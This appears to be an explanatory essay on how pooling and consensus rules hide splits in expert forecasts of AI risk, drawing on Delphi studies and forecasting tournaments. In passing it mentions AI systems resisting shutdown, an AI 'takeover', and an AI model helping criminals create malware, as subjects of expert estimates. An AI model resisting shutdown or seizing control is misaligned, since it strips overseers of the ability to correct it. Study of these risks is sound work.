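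The logarithmic pool of the same ten curves is a single bell curve centred on −2.76, or 6.0%. A product is large only where all of its factors are reasonably large, so the pool concentrates on values that both camps find barely plausible. Its standard deviation stays at 1 however far apart the camps are. The range within one standard deviation of the centre runs from 2.3% to 14.7% and contains nobody's best guess, so a reader would get the impression that the panel was fairly sure of something none of its members thought.

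This merging happens whenever every expert's density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm bends downwards everywhere, as a bell curve's does. Apart from the rescaling, the logarithm of the logarithmic pool is the weighted average of the experts' log densities. An average of curves that all bend downwards also bends downwards, so the pool is log-concave too, and a log-concave density can't have two separate peaks. *LLM-Prior* (2025) cites a theorem that the logarithmic pool is the only rule that always preserves log-concavity. The theorem doesn't cover experts whose distributions have very heavy tails, and their logarithmic pool can keep two peaks. The pool also doesn't remove peaks that are already in every expert's own distribution.

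Some researchers count the merging as an advantage. *Distributed Estimation using Bayesian Consensus Filtering* (2014), a paper on networks of agents that jointly track a target, criticises the linear pool because its many peaks leave "no clear choice" of a shared estimate. The target has only one position, and the network needs a single estimate of it. But an assessor who wants to know whether experts are divided needs the peaks that the logarithmic pool removes.

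### Within-expert and between-expert variance

With a linear pool of distributions, an analyst can calculate how much of the total spread comes from experts' own uncertainty and how much from disagreement. Let expert i's distribution have mean mᵢ and variance sᵢ², and let m be the mean of the pool. Someone who draws an expert at random, and then draws a value x from that expert's distribution, will find it at a distance from the pooled mean of

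x − m = (x − mᵢ) + (mᵢ − m)

The variance is the average of the square of this distance. Squaring the right-hand side gives (x − mᵢ)², (mᵢ − m)² and a cross term, 2(x − mᵢ)(mᵢ − m). For any one expert, x − mᵢ averages zero, so the cross term disappears and leaves

total variance = weighted average of sᵢ² + weighted average of (mᵢ − m)²

The first part is the average within-expert variance. The second is the variance of the experts' means, which measures disagreement between experts. Statisticians call this decomposition the law of total variance.

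The largest application to AI forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three monthly surveys, in which 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. For many quantities, such as the share of US work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030, each expert gave a median forecast, a lower quartile that they thought the true value had a 25% chance of falling below, and an upper quartile that they thought it had a 25% chance of exceeding.

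Murphy and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each expert's three numbers, combined the curves in a linear pool and split the variance into within-expert uncertainty and between-expert disagreement. Across all the questions of this kind, uncertainty made up 49% of the variance and disagreement 51%. The balance varied with the time horizon. For work hours, disagreement accounted for 35% of the variance in the forecasts for 2025 and 47% in those for 2030.

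These shares depend partly on the curves. Half of each expert's probability lies outside the two quartiles, where the expert gave no numbers and the curve's assumed shape determines how the probability is spread. Variance is especially sensitive to values far from the mean, and Murphy and colleagues warn that their results may be less reliable there. The raw answers support the same conclusion, at least for work hours in 2030, where the experts differed from one another about as much as the typical expert doubted their own forecast. The middle half of the experts' median forecasts ran from 9% to 30%, and the typical expert's own quartiles were 9% and 28%.

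But very different panels can produce a ratio near one half. The wide single hump in the first section had answers from 2% to 38% and a variance of 105. Suppose those answers are forecasts of an industry's growth, which can be negative, and each expert's own uncertainty has a standard deviation of 10 points, or a variance of 100. Then 49% of the total variance is within experts and 51% is between them, the same split as LEAP's. Now suppose that five experts forecast 10% and five forecast 30%, each with the same uncertainty. The variance of their means is also 100, so the split is 50% to 50%, almost identical to the first panel's, even though only the second panel is divided into camps.

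A chart of the pooled distribution wouldn't show the camps. Their centres are exactly two standard deviations apart, which is just too close to produce separate peaks. If two equal camps agree perfectly among themselves and every expert's uncertainty is a bell curve of the same width, the pooled distribution has two peaks only when disagreement between the camps makes up more than half of the variance. To find the camps, an analyst has to plot each expert's central estimate.

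LEAP's 49/51 result also leaves out yes-or-no events, for which experts gave a single probability. The variance formula still works for these events, but the within-expert part becomes the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is largest when experts answer 50% and doesn't measure how much they doubt their own answers. Disagreement makes up 35% of the variance for the agency's divided panel and 30% for the long-tailed panel, which has no second peak, so a reader couldn't tell from the percentages alone which panel was split.

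Karger and colleagues' economists disagreed much less than LEAP's experts, at least by this measure. They forecast economic outcomes for 2030 and 2050, overall and assuming rapid AI progress, and gave their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. These percentiles let Karger and colleagues divide the variance into four parts. The figures below are for forecasts of growth in gross domestic product (GDP) in 2030.

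| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth, given the pace of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth, given the pace of AI progress | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the pace of AI progress | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the pace of AI progress | 0.3% |

The two kinds of disagreement add up to about 16%, compared with 51% in LEAP. Across the five outcomes and two dates that Karger and colleagues report for economists, the total ranges from 7% for median household income in 2030 to 40% for labour force participation in 2050. The studies also differ in the experts surveyed and the percentiles requested, and Karger and colleagues dropped mathematically inconsistent forecasts. Much of the gap is probably due to the subject matter, since economists have decades of data on GDP, while many of LEAP's questions are about technologies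 that people have only just begun to use.

The economists disagreed about AI progress, even though this disagreement accounts for only 0.3% of the variance. A quarter of them gave slow progress a chance of 16.8% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The disagreement adds little to the variance because they expected fairly similar growth in every scenario, with medians of 2.0% a year under slow progress and 3.3% under rapid progress. A variance share measures how much a disagreement matters for the forecast quantity, not how deep it is. Two camps with opposite views of AI could produce a share close to zero if asked about something AI hardly affected.

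Karger and colleagues acknowledge that a linear pool may not give the most accurate forecast. They use it because methods designed for calibration "will collapse disagreement between forecasters", and they wanted to study that disagreement.

### Pooled figures in models of AI misuse

Quantitative risk models take expert estimates as inputs, so a pooled figure can enter a long calculation without showing how the experts were divided. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study on one step of a cyberattack. Cybersecurity experts were asked how likely a criminal group was to succeed in creating malware with the help of an AI model, given the hardest security puzzle that the model could solve. They were told to assume that the chance was 25% without AI. Seven experts answered the questions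 on every puzzle, and the organisers excluded the answers of two people who had misread the question.

For the hardest puzzle, which had taken the fastest human team five and a half hours, the experts' final answers were 70%, 70%, 75%, 38% and 38%. The three experts who gave high answers argued that many criminal groups lack technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model. The two who gave low answers argued that solving isolated puzzles is weak evidence of the ability to do the messy work of making real malware. The two sides' separate discussions may have helped create the split, and five answers are far too few for a statistical test, but the sides clearly differ in their reasoning as well as their estimates.

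The mean of the five answers is 58.2% and the logarithmic pool is 59.0%. The two results are close because no answer is near 0 or 100%, but both are at least 11 points from the nearest expert's answer. Murray and colleagues write in their summary that a model able to solve the whole set of puzzles would raise the chance of success to 40–65%, a range that contains none of the five answers. They plot the two groups separately and publish every estimate, so readers can see the division. But their main curve runs through the means, and their fitting method gives less weight to puzzles on which the experts disagreed more.

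Pooling distorts the result more when a model multiplies several estimates together. Suppose an attack requires two steps to succeed, and the agency's six low experts give each step a 1% chance while the four high experts give each step 50%. Averaging each step first and then multiplying gives 20.6% × 20.6% = 4.2%, while calculating each expert's answer for the whole attack and then averaging gives 0.6 × 0.01% + 0.4 × 25% = 10.0%. With three steps, the figures are 0.9% and 5.0%. Averaging each step separately combines one camp's view of the first step with the other camp's view of the second, which nobody on the panel believes. Using the median at each step would give 0.01% for two steps, which is the low camp's answer.

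*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) avoids this error by taking all the estimates in each simulation run from a single expert. Its nine human experts estimated one of the study's nine attack scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company. The mean annual loss for that scenario was higher than the loss in at least three quarters of the runs, because a minority of high runs pulled it up. A policymaker who received only the mean couldn't tell whether those high runs came from a few pessimistic experts or from the upper end of every expert's range.

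Murray and colleagues also warn against averaging best guesses directly. Experts tend to report the most likely value, which can be far below the mean of their distribution. For quantities such as the number of attacks, the model calculates the mean as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6. If an expert's distribution runs from 10 to 150 attacks and the most likely number is 20, the mean is 40.

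Pooled figures can affect the elicitation itself. In their general method for AI risk models, Murray and colleagues summarise the first round of answers by the median, to reduce the influence of outliers, before the experts discuss them. They also look for questions with high disagreement. Without this safeguard, the agency's experts would begin their discussion with a summary of 1%, and four of the ten would appear to be outliers.

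The ransomware study uses the group mean to judge the experts' confidence. Murray and colleagues reason that experts who are far from the mean should give wider ranges, and they calculate how closely each expert follows this pattern. The correlations run from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, and Murray and colleagues suggest that some experts may be over- or underconfident. That reading is fair if the experts form one group, but if they form two, the mean falls between them, and experts who are confident in their own camp's theory will get low scores on the questions where the camps are furthest apart.

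Simulated experts could also hide a split. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought it promising that language models' risk estimates can correlate highly with those of human experts. But a simulated panel could match the human average on every question without reproducing the disagreement. In the ransomware study, the simulated experts' estimates varied less than the human experts' estimates and were up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues suggest that the smaller variation could reflect either real agreement or a lack of diversity among the simulated experts.

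## How consensus thresholds hide a split

Many expert surveys report the average answer and use a consensus threshold to report whether the experts agree. The threshold reduces all the answers to a yes or a no, so readers can learn even less from it than from the mean about how the answers are distributed.

Suppose the fictional agency recruits another ten experts. Seven put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and three put it at 50%. If the agency requires 70% agreement, it can report a consensus that the risk is below 10%, although the mean of the ten answers is 15.7%. The agency's original panel split six to four, so under the same rule the agency would report "no consensus". It would also report "no consensus" for a panel whose answers were spread evenly from 2% to 15%, with six below 10%. One expert's answer can switch the result from "consensus" to "no consensus", and readers can't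 tell from either phrase whether the panel is split into two camps.

### The common rules

The most common rule for declaring consensus is percent agreement, the share of experts who choose a given answer or group of answers. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 Delphi studies from 2018 to 2021 and found that 81% used percent agreement. Other studies declare consensus if the interquartile range is narrow enough. A third rule counts the experts whose answers lie within a set distance of the median. The table applies these three rules to four fictional panels of ten.

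| Panel | Share below 10% | Share within 5 points of the median | Interquartile range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight at 1%, two at 50% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Seven at 1%, three at 50% | 70% | 70% | 49 |
| Six at 1%, four at 50% | 60% | 60% | 49 |
| 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14 and 15% | 60% | 60% | 7 |

Percent agreement and closeness to the median give the same results for the last two panels, even though one has two camps and the other has none. The interquartile range distinguishes them, but it leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the answers. In the first panel it is therefore zero, which would normally count as perfect agreement, and it would still be zero if the two dissenters answered 99%.

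The interquartile range also depends on the size of the panel. Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015), in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, simulated three-round Delphi studies in which experts began with random ratings from 1 to 10 and then moved towards the nearest cluster of opinion. Across panels of 6 to 50 experts, the typical interquartile range varied by about 3.6 points out of a possible 9. If consensus requires a range of, say, two points, the result could therefore depend on how many experts were invited.

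Some of the nine indices count pairs of experts who agree. This seems to detect camps better, but it can still give the same score to a panel with two camps and a panel with one camp and scattered dissenters. The agency's six-to-four panel has 45 possible pairs. Fifteen pairs agree within the larger camp and six within the smaller one, so pairwise agreement is 21/45, or 47%. If the four dissenters had all given different answers, it would have been 33%. But a panel in which seven experts agree and the other three all give different answers also has 21 agreeing pairs, so it also scores 47%.

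A stability rule instead ends the study when answers stop changing between rounds. Hsu and Sandford (2007), in *The Delphi Technique*, report that Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer recommended it in 1975 because they considered percentages inadequate. Its advantage is that experts don't have to agree. If the agency's experts stayed at six to four for three rounds, the agency could stop and report the split. It would have to track each expert's answers, though, because the percentages don't change when two experts swap sides. Stability is also poorly defined, and *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, a narrative review, concludes that nobody yet knows whether it is a valid reason to stop. Only 9% of the studies in Schifano and Niederberger's review used it, while 30% stopped after a preset number of rounds.

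### Where 70% and 75% come from

The usual percentages are conventions. Hsu and Sandford trace a 70% rule to a 1982 work by Green, who suggested that at least 70% of the panel should rate an item 3 or 4 on a four-point scale and that the median should be at least 3.25. Since the ratings are whole numbers, an ordinary median can reach 3.25 only if at least half of the panel gives the top rating. The median condition makes Green's rule much stricter than asking 70% of experts to agree at least mildly, which a study might do today. Hsu and Sandford also cite a 1983 rule from Ulschak requiring 80% of votes to fall within two categories of a seven-point scale.

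*Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014) reviewed a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. Percent agreement was the most common definition of consensus, used by 25 studies, and the median threshold was 75%. The review describes what researchers did and provides no evidence that panels with 75% agreement are right more often than panels with 65%. The simulation by Birko and colleagues doesn't provide any either, since it tests how indices respond to the design of a study and doesn't compare cut-offs.

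In Schifano and Niederberger's later sample, 87 studies used a consensus threshold of 70%, 67 used 80% and 49 used 75%. Thresholds ranged from 40% to 100%. Schifano and Niederberger correctly advise researchers that a cut-off below 70% is unusual in the health sciences, but custom is a weak reason to prefer a threshold. The choice between the three most common thresholds also matters less than it seems. The median panel in their review had 26 experts in the last round, and on a panel that size, 70% means 19 experts, 75% means 20 and 80% means 21.

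The labels for levels of agreement vary more than the thresholds do. *A Delphi-method-based consensus guideline for definition of treatment-resistant depression for clinical trials* called 51–60% agreement "weak consensus" and 61–94% "moderate consensus". Schifano and Niederberger mention one scheme in which 60% is moderate consensus and another in which it is only majority agreement. The agency could therefore describe its six-to-four panel as having no consensus, weak consensus or moderate consensus, and cite a precedent for each.

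### How chance can create a consensus

A panel of 20 experts just meets a 70% consensus threshold if 14 agree. If the 20 are a random sample of their field, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the field that agrees runs from about 48% to 86%. The result is therefore compatible with both an evenly divided field and one with only a small minority of dissenters.

A divided field can also produce a panel with a consensus by chance. Suppose exactly half of a large field puts the risk below 10% and the other half puts it above. If the agency drew ten experts at random, it would find at least seven on the same side 34% of the time. Half of those panels would have a consensus that the risk is low, and half that it is high. With 20 experts, the chance of at least 14 on one side is still 12%. If the field is divided 60 to 40 in favour of the low estimate, that side reaches 70% in 38% of ten-person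 panels and 25% of twenty-person panels.

These figures are optimistic, because organisers usually pick Delphi panellists for their expertise or through colleagues, not at random. Schifano and Niederberger note that such panels are not claimed to be statistically representative. If the organiser knows more people in one camp than in the other, a larger panel won't correct the imbalance.

### Merged answers and missing dissenters

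A percentage means little until we know which answers count as agreement. In 45% of the studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, researchers combined adjacent points on the scale, such as "agree" and "strongly agree". Only 14% counted a single point. The experts who developed DELPHISTAR, a reporting guideline for Delphi studies, also combined points. According to *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, the guideline contains the items that at least 75% of respondents rated 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale.

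Merging scale points does little harm when the question is whether to put an item on a checklist, since a 6 and a 7 both mean yes, but it does more harm when the question is about risk. If the agency counts everyone who answers 10% or more as agreeing that the risk is "substantial", experts who answer 12% and 90% count toward the same consensus. The number of points on the scale matters too. Schifano and Niederberger cite a comparison of three-, five- and nine-point scales, all with a 75% cut-off. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least, but the researchers had merged different numbers of points on each.

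The percentage can also rise because participants drop out. *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* (Holey, Feeley and colleagues, 2007) describes a three-round Delphi study in which 12 health students rated statements about teamwork. The table gives the results for one statement.

| Round | Students who answered | Students who agreed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 7 | 58% |
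| 2 | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| 3 | 12 | 7 | 58% |

The same number of people agreed with the statement in every round. Two students didn't answer in the second round, and both disagreed when they returned for the third. With a 70% threshold, a study that ended after two rounds would have reported a consensus only because those two were absent.

Two common practices would have made this mistake permanent. Many Delphi studies invite only the people who completed the previous round, so the two students could not have returned. Many also remove an item from the questionnaire once it reaches the threshold, so the organisers would never have seen agreement fall back to 58%. In studies where the panel didn't grow, Schifano and Niederberger found that it shrank by an average of 19% between the first and last rounds. They quote other researchers who suspect that people with minority opinions are more likely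 to leave, though few studies investigate why experts drop out. Inviting everyone to every round is a simple precaution. In an experiment they cite, this gave a response rate of 61%, compared with 46% when the organisers invited only those who had answered before.

A panel can also lack dissenters from the start. Hsu and Sandford's criteria for choosing panel members include a willingness to revise earlier judgments "for the purpose of reaching or attaining consensus". An organiser who applied this strictly would exclude the people most likely to form a lasting minority. Dissenters who do join may feel pressure to conform, which is a separate problem because it changes their answers.

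### Unanimity

When a panel unanimously accepts a statement, it has no dissenting camp on that statement. If ten experts from rival schools of thought all sign the sentence "the risk is between 5% and 10%", that is a remarkable agreement. But a unanimity rule also gives every member a veto. If each expert independently has a 95% chance of accepting a statement, ten experts will all accept it 60% of the time, 20 experts 36% of the time, and 100 experts less than 1% of the time. A failed vote also doesn't show how large the disagreement is, since a panel divided 19 to 1 gets the same result as one divided 10 to 10.

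A group that must agree can often do so by choosing vaguer words. The agency's ten experts can't agree on a probability, but all of them could sign the statement "an AI catastrophe cannot be ruled out". The more often a group has to rewrite a sentence to satisfy its last objector, the less a decision-maker is likely to learn from it. Governments face a similar incentive when they approve the climate panel's summaries line by line. Rewording can have the same effect in a Delphi study, even when the organisers don't require unanimity. Holey and colleagues rephrased some statements between rounds to move towards consensus, so part of any rise in agreement could come from the new wording.

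Experts can give unanimous answers without sharing evidence. In the simulation by Birko and colleagues, the experts' first answers were random, but the share of questions that ended in unanimity varied by 25 percentage points, depending on how readily the experts moved towards their cluster's opinion.

### The case for a threshold fixed in advance

Despite these faults, researchers have good reason to set a threshold before the survey begins. Otherwise, they can look at the results and then choose a definition that gives them a consensus. In 86 of the 100 studies that Diamond and colleagues reviewed, the researchers concluded that their panel had reached consensus, but only 42 of those studies had set a threshold value in advance. Reporting had not improved much by the later review, by Schifano and Niederberger. Researchers stated in 36% of studies that they had defined consensus beforehand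 and in 3% that they had defined it afterwards. In the other 61%, the timing was unclear.

Under CREDES, a checklist for Delphi studies reproduced in *Youth-developed recommendations on public health planning for future pandemics*, researchers should define consensus in advance unless the study is exploratory. They should also plan what to do if the panel doesn't reach it. This protects both the minority and the reader, because an organiser who wants agreement can't keep adding rounds until the panel agrees or lower the threshold when it doesn't.

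A threshold is most useful when a group has to choose something. A medical society writing a guideline must either include a recommendation or leave it out, and a 75% rule is a reasonable way to decide. An agency estimating risk doesn't have to choose one answer and discard the rest. If seven experts out of ten say 1%, it doesn't follow that the risk is 1%, and the agency can keep the other three answers. The argument for fixing a rule in advance is sound, but it supports honest reporting of how many experts agreed, not treating the majority's answer as the panel's estimate.

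### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) shows both a careful consensus threshold and what can happen without one. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, including fraud, environmental harm, misaligned AI and AI-enabled weapons. In September 2025 the experts gave their first ratings and could explain them. In October, and again in November, they saw charts of everyone's answers, along with anonymous comments, and could revise their own. In total, 214 experts (79%) completed all three rounds. Except for a question about their main concerns, experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

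For each risk, the experts used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable groups such as AI users and AI developers are, and how responsible each group is for dealing with it. Saeri and colleagues declared consensus if at least 90% of the ratings were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. However, the supplementary material gives the second figure as more than 50%, and its chart captions give only the 90% condition.

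This rule is stricter than 70% agreement. There is no consensus if more than a tenth of the experts are two or more points away from the median, so a result with a large camp at the other end of the scale can't count as consensus. A split between camps one point apart still can. If 65% of the experts call a group "highly vulnerable" and 35% call it "extremely vulnerable", both conditions are met.

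Saeri and colleagues found that experts reached consensus on 81% of the combinations of risk and group with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". They conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable and diverge on the middle ratings.

Part of this gap may be arithmetic. "Extremely vulnerable" is the highest rating, so it can be the median only if at least half of the experts choose it. Cells with that median therefore start close to the 60% requirement, and they meet a 50% requirement almost automatically. The middle rating can be the median even if fewer than half of the experts choose it. Suppose a quarter of the experts choose 2, half choose 3 and a quarter choose 4. Everyone is within one point of the median, but the panel fails the 60% requirement because only half of the ratings are on the median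 itself. A panel with half its ratings at 1 and half at 5 also has a median of 3, and it fails too. The 14% figure doesn't show how many of the remaining cells resemble each of these panels.

Saeri and colleagues set no consensus threshold for severity. They asked each expert to divide 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). They argue that forcing experts to pick one level would have hidden how unsure each person was, and that ordinary consensus thresholds don't suit answers given as distributions. This is a good reason to avoid a threshold, but the averages they report instead can also hide a split.

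The experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is at least 10% for 18 of the 24 AI risks if organisations and governments take no new measures against them. With practical, cost-effective measures, it stays above 10% for five risks and is at least 5% for all 24. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the public summary of the study, leads with the first result and says that experts "judged" these risks to be at least that likely. An average would also be 10% if four-fifths of the experts answered 2% and one-fifth answered 42%, so it doesn't show that most experts gave at least 10%, as a reader could easily assume from this wording.

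In discussing the study's limitations, Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts "diverge sharply" on how much probability to give to catastrophic outcomes. They published a 95% confidence interval for each average, from which we can estimate how far apart the experts were. The interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean, and the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of experts. The last column of the table uses this to estimate the standard deviation for the five risks with the highest average severity, assuming that everyone who claimed expertise in a risk rated it. If fewer did, the true figures are somewhat lower.

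| Risk | Experts | Average chance of catastrophe | 95% interval for the average | Implied standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 27 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 29 |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 29 |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 20 |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 20 |

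The standard deviation is larger than the average for all five risks. Since nobody can answer below zero, many experts must have given low figures while some gave very high ones. The fictional panels in the first section had similar standard deviations, 22 points for the panel with a long tail and 24 for the one with two peaks. The published averages and intervals therefore show that the experts disagreed widely, but not whether they formed camps.

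The severity charts don't show whether experts are split, because they average all the experts' distributions. Saeri and colleagues note that this average puts substantial weight on both moderate and catastrophic harm, and they suggest that experts are unsure how large the harm will be, not whether it will occur. That may be right, but the average would look the same if some experts were confident of moderate harm and others were confident of catastrophe.

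The experts' comments on misaligned AI suggest different theories of the risk. Some thought it unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic", while others found it implausible with current designs. One argued that harm would come from human values in the model because AI has no goals of its own. The comments can't show how many experts held each view, but the data are public, so an analyst could plot each expert's probability of catastrophe and look for a second peak.

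Saeri and colleagues also asked all 272 experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, but only 26.8% of the experts picked it. Saeri and colleagues note that the panel may also be more worried than other experts, because people could nominate themselves and rated the risks they specialised in.

### Methods that look for dissent

Some methods have a rule for disagreement as well as one for agreement. The best known is the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, developed to judge when a medical procedure is worth its risks. Experts rate each use of the procedure from 1 (inappropriate) to 9 (appropriate). A panel of eight to ten disagrees if at least three experts rate a use 1–3 and at least three rate it 7–9. Panels of 11 to 13 need four at each end, and panels of 14 to 16 need five. If the panel disagrees, the method classifies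 that use as uncertain, whatever the median rating is.

With ten experts, a seven-to-three division between the two ends of the scale therefore counts as disagreement, although it would satisfy a 70% threshold. But ten ratings spread evenly from 1 to 9 can also have three at each end, so disagreement under the rule doesn't imply two camps. The rule also detects camps only if they are at opposite ends. If the agency divided the range from 0 to 100% into nine equal bands, its original panel would have six experts in band 1 and four in band 5, because 50% is in the middle of the scale. This wouldn't count as disagreement, even though the two estimates differ by a factor of 50. To use the rule for probabilities, an assessor would have to define the bands differently, for example by spacing them evenly in log-odds.

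The Policy Delphi, which Murray Turoff proposed in 1970, is a version of the Delphi survey designed to bring out the strongest opposing positions on a policy and the reasons for them. Its organisers therefore recruit people who are likely to disagree. Participants typically rate how desirable and how feasible each option is, how important each issue is, and how confident they are in the arguments.

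A Policy Delphi on European AI governance could ask whether independent evaluators should test every new general-purpose model before its release. One participant might oppose this because there are too few qualified evaluators, and another because companies should be free to release what they build. Both would mark "disagree" on an ordinary agreement scale. If the survey rated desirability and feasibility separately, the first could call the proposal desirable but infeasible, and the second could call it feasible but undesirable. More evidence about the supply of evaluators might change the first participant's mind, but probably not the second's. Saeri and colleagues similarly consider the disagreement in their results about who is vulnerable to be largely factual, and the disagreement about who is responsible to be largely a matter of values.

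A Policy Delphi can't measure how common each position is, because an organiser who recruits five advocates for each side will find an even split whatever the rest of the field thinks. The method is also rare, at least in health research, where Schifano and Niederberger found only isolated cases among their 287 studies.

An assessor who has already run an ordinary Delphi study can use dissent analysis, a set of checks on the final answers. The assessor looks for two peaks in the answers to each question, reads the reasons outliers gave, compares subgroups, and examines whether experts tend to predict the outcomes they want. The first check can use the plots and dip test described earlier and needs only the individual answers, which the organisers already have.

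Analysing dissent raises a problem similar to choosing consensus thresholds after the fact. Saeri and colleagues' ratings of vulnerability cover 24 risks and seven groups, or 168 combinations. If an analyst tested each one for a second peak with a 5% false alarm rate, about eight would appear split even if none were. The analyst should therefore decide which questions to test and how strong the evidence must be before seeing the data, as a careful organiser does when setting a consensus threshold.

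## Do the camps converge after argument and new evidence?

An agency that finds two camps in its first round of answers doesn't yet know whether the disagreement will last. The experts may have read the question differently, or one camp may have missed an argument that would change its mind. Two projects, in 2022 and 2023, tested whether forecasters who disagreed would converge. Both ended with the sides almost as far apart on the risk of extinction from AI as when they began.

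### Three ways a split can end

A split is easiest to end when it comes from a misunderstanding about what the agency means by a catastrophe. If the agency tells everyone to count only human extinction, and the four experts who answered 50% switch to 1%, the split ends without anyone learning anything about AI. To show that the definition caused the switch, the agency would have to record which definition each expert first used, and collect new estimates after setting a single definition but before letting the experts argue.

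An expert who has been persuaded to move from 1% to 10% should be able to name the argument or fact responsible, and the expert's other forecasts that depend on it should change too. For example, if the expert now believes that AI systems will tend to resist being shut down, the estimate for loss of control should rise, while the estimate for misuse may not change. The expert should also give about the same new estimate when the agency asks again in private some weeks later.

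Experts can also conform, moving towards their colleagues' answers without learning a new reason to. Psychologists distinguish normative influence, the wish to fit in, from informational influence, in which people treat others' opinions as evidence. Anonymity in a Delphi study weakens the wish to fit in, but participants still see where the majority stands. Following the majority can be sensible, because nine colleagues may well know something the tenth doesn't, but it is much less sensible if the nine were following one another. In an experiment that Jan Lorenz and three colleagues published in 2011, 144 students answered factual questions several times. When students saw other people's answers, their own answers converged without becoming more accurate as a group.

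To detect conformity, the agency could show half of its experts only the others' numbers and the other half only the others' reasons. If the experts who saw only numbers converge just as much, the arguments weren't needed for convergence. News can also change experts' estimates during a study, so the organisers should ask why each estimate changed, or keep a comparison group that doesn't join the discussion.

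### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters, generalists who had been highly accurate in past forecasting tournaments, and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Participants forecast alone, then discussed the questions within their own group, then worked in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The accuracy rewards gave little incentive on the question that divided participants most, extinction by 2100, because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction.

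In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the median forecasts for AI. A catastrophe here means an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Outcome caused by AI by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' median forecast for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that after four months of discussion "neither side materially moved the other's views". The organisers defined these two subgroups by training and track record, so the medians could differ this much even if many superforecasters were more worried than many experts.

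Readers and participants suggested reasons why the discussion had failed. The blogger Scott Alexander thought many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months was too short to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions. One participant had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another said teams posted fewer comments as the tournament went on. If these critics were right, better-prepared people with more time should have converged.

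### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. It recruited 11 "sceptics", who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and 11 "concerned" participants, whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers, and the organisers found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

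The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side in which both had to summarise the other's position. The sceptics also read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The project was therefore a more thorough test of whether the case for concern persuades sceptics than of whether the sceptics' case reassures worried people.

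| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean after | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range after | 0.0001–2% | 2.4–55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. In log-odds it shrank by only 8%, because a drop from 25% to 20% is small on that scale and the sceptics hardly moved.

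Argument explains little of even this change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, which may be a case of persuasion. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover" that falls short of it, which looks more like clarifying the question. The sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

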